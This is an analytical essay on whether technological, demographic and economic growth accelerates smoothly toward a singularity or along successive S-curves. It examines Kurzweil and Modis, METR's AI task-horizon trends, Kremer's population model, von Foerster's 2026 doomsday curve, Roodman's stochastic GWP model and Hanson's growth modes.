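Modis has a better argument, which these misses don't weaken. He accepts that new S-curves follow old ones, but points out that the whole cascade can form a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Both sequences ended because there are only so many stable elements to discover and places in Italy that need a railway. The fourth row of the table shows a cascade of this kind.

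Modis adds that the steps in such a cascade are longest around the middle of the large curve and get shorter as it nears its ceiling. By his estimate, a worker who sees the names on computer boxes change three times as often as before could infer that the technology behind them is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil takes shorter technological generations as a sign of acceleration. Shorter generations are consistent with both views, and the only way to choose between the two is to check whether each generation brings a larger or smaller gain than the last.

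In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says he never claimed that all exponential trends continue. His law is about basic measures of information technology, such as calculations per second per dollar, so he excludes GDP, population and the number of internet users. He expects even transistor counts to follow an S-curve, since they belong to a single technology. He says that calculations per dollar had grown for more than a century without slowing down, and that the physics of computation allows them to improve by a further factor of trillions.

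Both men therefore expect a ceiling but disagree about how far away it is. Kurzweil is right that physical limits on computing are a better guide than the bend in US oil production. But a trillionfold increase is only 40 doublings, so at his pace of one a year computing would reach the limit in about 40 years. Even if physics allows that increase, engineers may not find the technologies to achieve it, or nobody may pay for them. Kurzweil also weakens his law as an argument about history in general by restricting it to information technology.

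### Long records of technological progress

The best statistical support for Kurzweil comes from researchers with no stake in his forecasts. In *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested six data series on storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, they could reject growth at a constant percentage rate but not growth with shrinking doubling times.

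This is good evidence that information technology sped up over the long run, but much weaker evidence that it sped up continuously. If progress had jumped once from a slow exponential to a fast one, for example when electronics replaced moving parts in the 1940s, the early doublings would also have taken longer than the later ones, and a test would also reject a single constant rate.

More recent figures for computing don't continue Kurzweil's sequence of doubling times of three years, two years and one. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that calculations per dollar, the measure Kurzweil calls basic, doubled about every two and a half years. The doubling time on that measure seems to have lengthened, although AI chips have gained more than this suggests by working with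 shorter, less precise numbers.

Outside information technology, a steady exponential is the usual pattern. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and two co-authors used cost and production data on 62 technologies to compare six forecasting formulas. They tested how well each formula predicted the later part of a series from the earlier part. The most accurate was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A formula in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year was almost as accurate, because production tended to grow exponentially. The rates differ greatly between products. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Farmer and François Lafond contrast solar modules, which became about 10% cheaper each year after 1980, with coal, whose price after inflation shows no lasting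 fall in more than a century.

Sometimes no new technology arrives to start the next S-curve. Alexander describes how the air speed record rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets and ramjets. It reached about 3,500 km/h in 1976 and has not been broken since. Engineers could probably go faster, but no government or company has wanted to pay for it. Airliners have become slower since Concorde retired in 2003 without a replacement. A forecast made in 1970 by extending the earlier S-curves could have looked convincing, but it would have been wrong about the next 50 years.

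Processor clock speed, the number of steps, or cycles, a chip performs each second, stalled after 2004 because faster chips became too hot to cool. Until then it had doubled every 2.7 years on average, from less than a million cycles a second in Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 to 3.8 billion in a 2004 Pentium 4. Two decades later, the fastest desktop processors peak at around 6 billion. Computers still kept improving because manufacturers put several processors on each chip and got more work out of every cycle.

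Kurzweil could count this as a success, since one method stalled and others took over. But the same reasoning could make his law impossible to refute. Clock speed was once a natural way to measure a computer, and it seemed basic until it stopped growing. A fair test of the law requires choosing the measure in advance.

### Curve fits to AI capability

Researchers studying recent AI chose a measure first, then argued over the shape of the curve as new data came in. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models a set of software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each one. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for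 o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fitted the data up to that date much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR saw no slowing that would justify a logistic curve, and noted that small changes in the early data would give such a curve a very different ceiling.

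Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the length of tasks that the 15 leading models released up to November 2025 could complete. The curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, had already passed on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the logistic curve because it measures errors in raw task length, so errors of a few minutes on the early models count for almost nothing and the fit depends on the last few models. METR had fitted the logarithm of task length, which gives every doubling the same weight. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were, and they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that continued exponential growth is plausible.

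A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed midpoint with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in the data of the time, so the ceiling could not be much above four and a half hours. On METR's revised set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon is about 3 hours, which would raise the ceiling to six hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had a horizon of 12 hours, twice the higher ceiling.

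That single result is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The range is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few harder ones to show its upper limit. The ends of the range differ by a factor of 13, far more than the factor of two by which a logistic curve falls below its exponential at the midpoint. The test could also produce the opposite error, because without sufficiently hard tasks, scores level off even if ability keeps rising. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

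METR has since extended the test to much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the result as continued exponential growth in some capabilities, with a doubling time of four months on the earlier chart, and weaker performance where success takes judgement. The models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. The early plateau has not arrived for tasks with checkable answers.

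The growth rate is more certain than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

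Another problem is that equal multiples of human time don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take 2. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute the exponential trend in the horizons, but a steady trend on METR's chart need not mean that ability is improving steadily.

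### Did new training methods start a new curve?

Reasoning models are the best candidate for a successor curve in AI. Developers first improved language models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. From late 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, they also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train models to work through a problem step by step before answering. Ge and colleagues think the older method was levelling off and reasoning kept overall growth going. They fitted an S-curve to each and estimated midpoints of November 2024 for the base models and June 2026 for reasoning.

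In Ge and colleagues' model, the two curves multiply. They also prove that for any product of S-curves that all start out growing and level off one after another, the percentage growth rate is highest at the beginning, drops a step each time one of the curves passes its midpoint, and ends near zero. The proof covers a fixed set of curves, so it doesn't imply a plateau if researchers keep adding new ones. Ge and colleagues agree that judging whether another breakthrough of that size is coming requires knowledge of the field.

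Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If reasoning had only offset a slowdown in gains from the older method, the pace would have stayed the same. But Greenblatt had thought a much bigger jump was possible and saw none, despite a great expansion of reinforcement learning.

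There are other explanations for at least part of the speed-up. The rise from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1 crosses the range where Nguyen and Fithian find that longer tasks are hardly more difficult, so it probably exaggerates what reasoning contributed at first. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, attributes much of the more recent gain to code interpreters, automatic checking and other tools around the model. If so, several modest curves were rising at once. AI may also be speeding up the research itself, as METR estimated for Anthropic in a November 2026 assessment summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

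Reasoning also differs from the successor technologies Kurzweil describes, such as the transistor, which replaced the vacuum tube. Reasoning needs a strong base model and multiplies what it can do, much as better algorithms multiplied the gains from faster processors in Grötschel's example. Calling reasoning a new S-curve is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the base-model curve had flattened. Developers kept improving both together, and the estimated midpoint of the base-model curve depends on the equation Ge and colleagues chose.

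*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, puts this curve's recent growth at tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold in METR's original estimate. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. While reinforcement learning uses 2% of a budget, a developer can expand it tenfold by moving resources from elsewhere. Once it uses half, moving resources can at most double it, and further growth has to come from bigger budgets or better methods. METR's November update shows no such slowdown yet on checkable tasks.

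Results from everyday work show the same trend, though less dramatically. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' estimated success rate on internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March, so task length at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of the METR chart predict. Seven months of data from one company are too little to show whether that slower growth is speeding up or slowing down.

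Without a good model of the process, Alexander would use Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. If the AI trend began in 2019, he would expect it to last another seven years, with a 22% chance it ends within two. The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Someone who thinks reasoning models began a new trend in late 2024 would expect only about two more years.

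## Population, ideas and the growth curve that pointed to 2026

Economists explain the growth of world population by a feedback loop between people and ideas, so there is no need to fall back on Lindy's law, which is for trends that nobody can explain. The loop predicts hyperbolic growth. In 1960 three researchers fitted a hyperbola to the population record and found that the curve reached infinity in 2026. That year has come, so population is a rare case in which a predicted singularity can be checked.

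### The loop between people and ideas

A field can feed only so many people, but any number of farmers can use the same method of crop rotation, and discovering it takes the same effort whether ten or a million of them use it. A population twice as large has about twice as many potential inventors, and everyone can eventually benefit from what each of them finds. Better methods raise output. As long as people live close to subsistence, the extra food keeps more children alive, and the population grows until income per person is back where it was. The larger population then has more inventors, so the next improvement comes sooner.

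Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this loop into equations. Let A be the level of technology and p the population, with a fixed amount of land. Output is A·p^α, where α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Income per person is therefore A·p^(α−1). Kremer then makes two assumptions:

- **Technology limits population.** This is Malthus's assumption. The population adjusts until income per person equals a fixed level, ȳ. Solving for p gives p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)), so population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If α is two thirds, it grows three times as fast.
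- **People produce ideas.** Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and inventions improve technology by a percentage. The growth rate of technology is then g·p, where g stands for research productivity per person.

Together they give

growth rate of population = g·p/(1−α).

The growth rate is proportional to the size of the population, which is the hyperbolic equation with a scale effect B of 1. Growth is still hyperbolic if ideas become harder to find, so that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, but B then falls to α, about two thirds.

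The long record fits this at least roughly. In Kremer's data, world population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BCE, by about 0.04% a year from then until the year 1, by 0.07% until 1600 and by 2% in the 1960s. His direct estimates of B range from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on how he weights the periods and where he ends the data. The early figures are very uncertain. For 4000 BCE, his main source gives a world population of 7 million, while another series he uses as a check gives 86.5 million. Still, the estimated growth rates differ by a factor of a thousand, so there is little doubt that population growth accelerated.

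Showing that population caused the acceleration is harder. Technology might have sped up independently, with population merely following. Kremer doubts this because the feedback from technology to its own growth would have to be so strong that a doubling of technology made its growth rate eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate rose nowhere near that much.

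### Five separated landmasses

Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world and almost ended contact between them. If these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more people. They should therefore have progressed faster if larger populations speed up technological change. The table compares the regions around 1500, just after Columbus's first voyage.

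| Landmass | Area, million km² | People, millions | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | the most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | no boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles |
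| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 | the inhabitants had died out |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by area. Kremer puts the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, or 1 in 120 if Flinders Island is included. The island's people died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

These odds overstate the evidence, because a large landmass has other advantages. It has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, for instance, and could become more technologically advanced even if the number of inventors were irrelevant. Tasmania may also illustrate a different process. Its people once made bone tools and later lost the skill, whereas no technology is ever lost in Kremer's basic model. Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) quotes an account of work by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich,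 who concluded that Tasmania's population, about 4,000 in the eighteenth century, had at some point become too small to pass complex skills from one generation to the next. That also ties technology to population, but it concerns very small groups and is weak evidence about a world of millions. Without the two small islands, three regions remain, and they would fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

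The model does worse on actual densities. To reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer needs an effect of population on growth about six times as strong as the one he finds in the long record. Even then, the model predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of his estimate of the real density. With an effect that strong, the Old World's population in 1500 would have been growing at 1.4% a year and would have reached infinity in about 70 years. World population actually grew at about 0.25% a year over the following century. Kremer calls the assumptions behind this calculation heroic. The experiment supports a link between population and technology, but it can't measure how strong the link is.

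### Doomsday on a Friday

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had reached the same kind of curve three decades earlier without any economics. They worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. They can form coalitions until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better. So they let the growth rate rise with population and fitted the resulting equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s:

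N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

Here N is the number of people and t is the year, so the bracket is the number of years left until the singularity. The typical error was about 7%. An exponent this close to 1 means B is also about 1, as in Kremer's model.

The decimals in 2026.87 correspond to 13 November, a Friday in 2026 and von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. The paper is playful elsewhere too. It predicts that our great-great-grandchildren will be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, since technology has always kept up. Run backwards, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

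The next table compares the formula with what happened. The actual populations for 1926 and 1976 are interpolations from Kremer's data, and the growth rates beside them are averages for the decade.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Formula's growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 1.86 | 1.92 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 1976 | 3.66 | 4.13 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2016 | 16.9 | 7.5 | 9.1% | 1.2% |

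To estimate the population in 1976, the formula divides 179 billion by the time remaining, 50.87 years, raised to the power 0.990. The divisor is 48.9, which gives 3.66 billion. The real population was 13% higher. For decades, the formula's estimates looked too low. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists an article he published in *Science* as late as 1987, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

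By then the forecast had already failed on the growth rate, the measure that mattered most. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, and in the mid-1970s it fell below the rate the formula required, which was still climbing. The population stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s because it had earlier grown faster than the formula predicted, so anyone who checked only the number of people would have noticed the failure about twenty years late. In November 2025, a year before the forecast date, the formula gave a population of 179 billion, while the actual figure was about 8.2 billion.

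### A slow curve and a fast one

The physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the population curve in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, using estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plots 1 divided by the population against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. Any departure from hyperbolic growth is then easy to spot.

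Until about 3000 BCE, population growth was close to exponential, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years. It then accelerated slowly, along a curve that would have reached infinity in 3130 and produced about 0.8 billion people by today. Around 1700 the curve became four times as steep, which moved the date at which it would reach infinity to 2030. The population followed this steeper curve for three centuries and departed from it after 2000.

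If Yakovenko is right, no single hyperbola fits the history of population growth. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Elizabeth I to within 110, but on Yakovenko's fit, someone extending the curve in 1690 would have been wrong by about 1,100 years. This also complicates Kremer's explanation, because a steeper line in his model means that each person contributes more to growth. Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels, and shows that population and atmospheric carbon dioxide rose together from 1700 to 2000. His explanation is plausible, but industry would have raised both, so the match does not show that fuel was the cause. Kremer's test finds a break at 1800 only if he ends his data in 1960.

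Yakovenko also makes a forecast. He replaces the infinity with a rounded peak,

N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²),

where C is 263 billion. The population then reaches a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030. The curve is symmetrical, so it should fall as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

The population has already passed that maximum. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations data, puts it at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026 and growing at 0.83% a year. Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which are only a few tens of millions lower. A 1% error in the height of the peak would be small, but its date is a bigger problem because growth would have to fall from 0.83% to zero in four years.

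Demographers expect that to take much longer. In the main projection of the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024), the population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. In the UN's scenario for low birth rates, which the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie describes in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), it peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053. Large generations born when families were bigger are now having children, so births stay high for decades after the number of children per woman has fallen. Yakovenko's equation leaves out this momentum because it contains only the total population and the date, not people's ages.

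He may still be right that the population will peak sooner than the main projection shows. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% chance of a peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. *Terra Incognita*, a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, projects a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, according to a summary by the Russian news site Псковская лента новостей, *Рождаемость в мире впервые опустилась ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*.

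### Why families broke the loop

The loop broke when rising output stopped leading to faster population growth. In country after country, death rates fell as food, hygiene and medicine improved, and birth rates fell some decades later. Demographers call this the demographic transition. Population grows very fast between the two declines, which is how the world reached its record growth rate in the 1960s. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, women had four children on average in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, close to the number needed to replace each generation.

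Von Foerster and colleagues thought that only deliberate control could achieve this. They imagined a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population, which would cut the average family to just over two children through measures such as taxes on larger families. China imposed limits on family size, but in most of the world families shrank to about that size without them.

In the fuller version of Kremer's model, the feedback between population and technology eventually causes the demographic transition. Even a well-fed population can grow only so fast, while technology keeps speeding up. Eventually output grows faster than population, and income per person starts to rise. Kremer assumes that extra income speeds up population growth when people are poor but slows it when they are rich. Higher wages make time spent raising children more expensive, and parents invest more in each child's education.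 Population growth then slows because people become richer, without any shortage of food or land.

But income cannot be the whole explanation. According to figures from Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, reported by Псковская лента новостей, fertility in Mexico is 1.51 children per woman, below the 1.57 of non-Hispanic white women in the United States, although Mexico's output per person is only about 28% of the American level. Tunisia's output per person is about 18% of the American level, and its fertility is 1.45. Birth rates are now falling at much lower incomes than they did in the countries that industrialised first.

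### Was the singularity cancelled?

Scott Alexander argues that the demographic transition cancelled the singularity. He points out that for most of history the world economy took less and less time to double, on a trend that pointed to a singularity in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 the doubling times stopped shrinking. He thinks this happened because societies began to use their wealth differently. Greater wealth used to produce more food, which supported more people, some of whom became inventors. Industrial societies put much of their wealth into machines such as tractors, which can replace farm workers but cannot invent anything. He thinks AI could restart the acceleration if it let societies turn wealth into researchers again.

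His graph makes the break look more sudden than it was, because it plots time as years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the most recent decades. Counting back from 2100 instead would make the break much less obvious. But the slowdown is real, since it also appears in ordinary growth rates.

The timing fits his explanation less well. By Korotayev and Tsirel's figures, world output growth fell by more than a third between the long upswing after the Second World War and the downswing that followed. Population growth barely changed, averaging 1.9% a year from 1950 to 1970 and 1.8% from 1970 to 1990, so the slowdown around 1970 must have come mostly from slower growth in output per person. A shortage of inventors cannot have caused it, because the population was still above the hyperbola and children born in the 1970s would not have become researchers until the 1990s.

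Alexander's argument is stronger as an explanation of why the acceleration did not resume. On von Foerster's curve, population growth would have reached 2.7% a year by 1990 and 9% by 2016, bringing more workers and, later, more inventors. Population did not grow that fast, so those extra workers and inventors never came. Whether output had been accelerating smoothly before then is a separate dispute, which David Roodman addresses with his model of GWP.

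The failed date refutes the forecast that population would keep following the hyperbola. It also shows that a curve can fit two thousand years of data, hold for decades after its publication and still fail when people change their behaviour. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that more researchers produce more progress, because that was a different step in the loop. The step that failed was the one from more food to more people, and people could still have gone on producing ideas at the same rate as before.

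Critics of that step can point out that China and India had huge populations but produced little new technology for much of the modern period. Kremer replies that poverty and bad institutions can hold back research, and that ideas cross borders. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, though Belgians invented little of it. His reply is reasonable, but it means that comparisons between countries in contact with one another can hardly test the theory. This is why the separated landmasses matter so much to his case.

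Kremer also shows that one equation for research can fit both the ancient acceleration and modern steady growth. It makes the technology added each year proportional to p^1.2·A^0.4. While food limits the population, the equation produces hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1. Once families' choices hold population growth at 1% a year, it produces steady technological growth of 2% a year. Kremer chose the two exponents to match these facts, so the fit shows only that the link between people and ideas is compatible with both periods.

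If the equation is right, technological growth would gradually fall towards zero once the number of researchers stopped rising, because each further percentage gain needs more research than the last. After population peaks, countries can delay this by training a larger share of their people as researchers, as they have done for decades, but that share cannot rise for ever.

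## Whether world output accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps

Gross world product (GWP) kept growing fast after families became smaller and population fell below its hyperbolic trend, so it is the better measure of whether the economy as a whole has been speeding up. By the usual estimates, GWP was about 46,000 times as large in 2019 as in 10,000 BCE, and its growth rate rose enormously over that period. Economists disagree about how the rate rose. Some think it climbed throughout, because innovation is faster in a larger economy, and that the farming and industrial revolutions were bumps on a single curve. Others think growth stayed roughly steady for long periods and jumped a few times, when people found a new way of making a living.

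### Roodman's curve with random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gave the smooth account its most careful statistical form. David Roodman wrote the paper at the funder Open Philanthropy, using data that end in 2019. His series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion, all in 1990 dollars. The model adds two terms to the hyperbolic equation:

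growth rate of GWP = s·Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is GWP. The first term is the growth from reinvesting output, and it rises with Y if the scale effect B is above zero. The second, δ, is a constant yearly gain or loss, such as the loss from tools wearing out and skills being forgotten. The continuous shocks represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman assumed their typical size is proportional to Y^(B/2), which keeps the mathematics solvable, though he concedes it may misstate how random history was.

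Kremer's population model also allowed for randomness, but it predicted each period's growth from the population at the start and then added a separate error. Roodman objects that a shock in one period also affects later ones. A plague leaves a smaller economy, which innovates less and grows more slowly for generations, while an early invention of the wheel would speed up later growth. Applying a model with separate errors to two successive five-year periods therefore gives a different result from applying the same kind of model once to ten years. This matters for a series in which the first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

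To let shocks affect later output, Roodman used a method from finance. Replacing Y with X = Y^(−B) turns his model into one that economists use for interest rates and have already solved. Given a starting value and a span of years, the solution gives the probability distribution of later values. Y is infinite when X reaches zero, so the solution also gives the probability and timing of an explosion. Roodman then looked for the values of s, B, δ and the size of the shocks that make the recorded series most probable, predicting each observation from the one before. When he tested the method on simulated histories with a known B, its estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method.

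### An explosion in 2047

For the real series, B is estimated at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means the growth rate rises by nearly half each time GWP doubles. Starting from the GWP of 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and the probability that no explosion ever happens is about 1 in 10^69.

That last number is the chance, if the equation is correct, that random shocks of the fitted size would hold down an economy as large as today's for ever. The chance that the economy follows some other equation is far greater and cannot be calculated from within the model.

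If the model starts in 10,000 BCE instead, it allows very different histories. The median date for output to explode is 1527 CE. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a less technical account of the work, graphs 20 simulations. In one, output explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it has not exploded by 5000 CE. So someone who believes in smooth acceleration can still think that the date of the industrial revolution was largely luck.

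The estimate of B varies moderately with the data, from 0.43 to 0.63, depending on whether the series begins in 10,000 BCE or a million years ago and whether it has one observation per year or per decade after 1950. The fit to the million-year series implies, oddly, that an economy that started where ours did would have had only a 2% chance of ever taking off, and would otherwise have dwindled. Roodman suggests that one set of parameters probably cannot cover the time both before and after people acquired language, so he prefers the shorter series.

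### Where the curve misses

Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each date and then predicting GWP at that date. If the model were right, the actual values would be scattered evenly across the range of its predictions, with no runs of high or low ones. With data up to 1700, the actual GWP of 1820, $741 billion, lies at the 95th percentile of the predictions. The values for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the fit includes the early industrial revolution. The values since 1990 are all low in the predicted range. The test therefore counts against a single smooth curve, and Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

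Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, points out in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* (Davidson, 2021) that the model's median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%, when growth over the previous 20 years had averaged about 3.5%. The equation predicts growth from the size of the economy alone and ignores its recent growth rate. On the model's central path, growth would be close to 9% a year by 2026, about three times the actual rate.

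Slow growth also does little to delay the predicted explosion. If GWP had grown by a steady 3% a year for the ten years after 2019, the explosion would move only from 2047 to about 2053 with the same parameters. This is because the economy would still have grown by a third, and in this model a larger economy is closer to exploding.

### What Roodman makes of infinity

Roodman does not expect infinite output. He thinks the model omits factors that can be ignored only while growth is slow. Inventions take time to spread, people change how much they save and invest, and production depends on a limited flow of energy. In one simulation, he added natural resources that economic activity uses up. Output took off as before, then collapsed when the resources ran out.

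He nevertheless takes the tendency to explode seriously, because it follows from ordinary growth theory once every input depends on output. In his example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. A generation later, reinvestment has doubled all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises by four units, from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36. Such models produce a constant growth rate only if the economist fixes the growth of some input from outside the model or chooses the parameters very precisely.

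Roodman therefore reads the infinity as a sign of instability. Output might soar, perhaps because of AI, or collapse, and he thinks a forecast of steady growth understates both risks. This is a reasonable lesson from the mathematics, but it is much vaguer than a date, because either a boom or a collapse would confirm it and only a long period of steady growth would count against it.

### Hanson's growth modes

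Robin Hanson explains the same rise in growth without assuming that the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. He divides history into long periods, called growth modes, each with its own roughly constant rate of world economic growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until 2000), he fitted this idea to estimates of world output over the past two million years.

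His first version simply adds several exponentials together. A fast-growing one that starts out tiny makes no visible difference for a very long time and then overtakes the rest. His preferred version combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where a sets how abrupt the change is. With a = 1 this is an ordinary sum, with a large a the economy switches almost at once, and with a near zero the change is very gradual. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He suggests that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other.

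| Mode | Doubling time of output | Start of dominance | Growth of output due to the mode | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE | about 480-fold | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | about 190-fold | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 580-fold | about 140 times |

Hunting has a predecessor in the last column because Hanson counts the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. Maximum brain size doubled about every 34 million years. He admits that brain size is not a measure of output.

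The 6.3-year doubling time for industry applies only once the change to industry is complete. The world economy has never doubled that quickly, and it took about 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his fit, the change is so gradual that it was only half complete in 2020. At that point, growth is the average of the old and new rates, or about 5.5% a year, compared with an actual rate of about 3%. Part of the gap comes from Hanson's data, which include an allowance for better products that adds roughly 0.7 percentage points a year to growth after 1800. Even so, his preferred model, like Roodman's, overpredicts recent growth.

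Hanson's model follows the historical record closely, with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has at most three, and the hyperbola lacked the random shocks that Roodman later added. In a more demanding test, Hanson fitted his models only to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials then predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it placed the change to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concludes that the models predict growth rates better than dates.

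### A mode that doubles in weeks

If the next growth mode sped up growth as much as earlier ones did, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson calls this result fantastic, but adds that a similar forecast would have seemed just as fantastic before farming or industry.

The narrow range gives a false impression of precision, because it comes from only three past speed-ups, one of which involves brain size, and all three calculations start from a 6.3-year doubling time that nobody has observed. With the sum of four exponentials, which splits the industrial era into a 58-year mode and a 15-year mode, the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a mailing-list message from June 1998, had put it between one month and four years. The final version of Hanson's paper, from December 2000, says that the pattern only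 "weakly suggests" a faster mode within a century. Hanson was describing nearly the same history each time, and the estimates changed because he changed the model.

The estimated date of the next growth mode is no more certain. If the industrial mode had ended after multiplying output by as much as the hunting or farming mode did, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Counting only growth during each mode's period of dominance gives 2067 or 2075.

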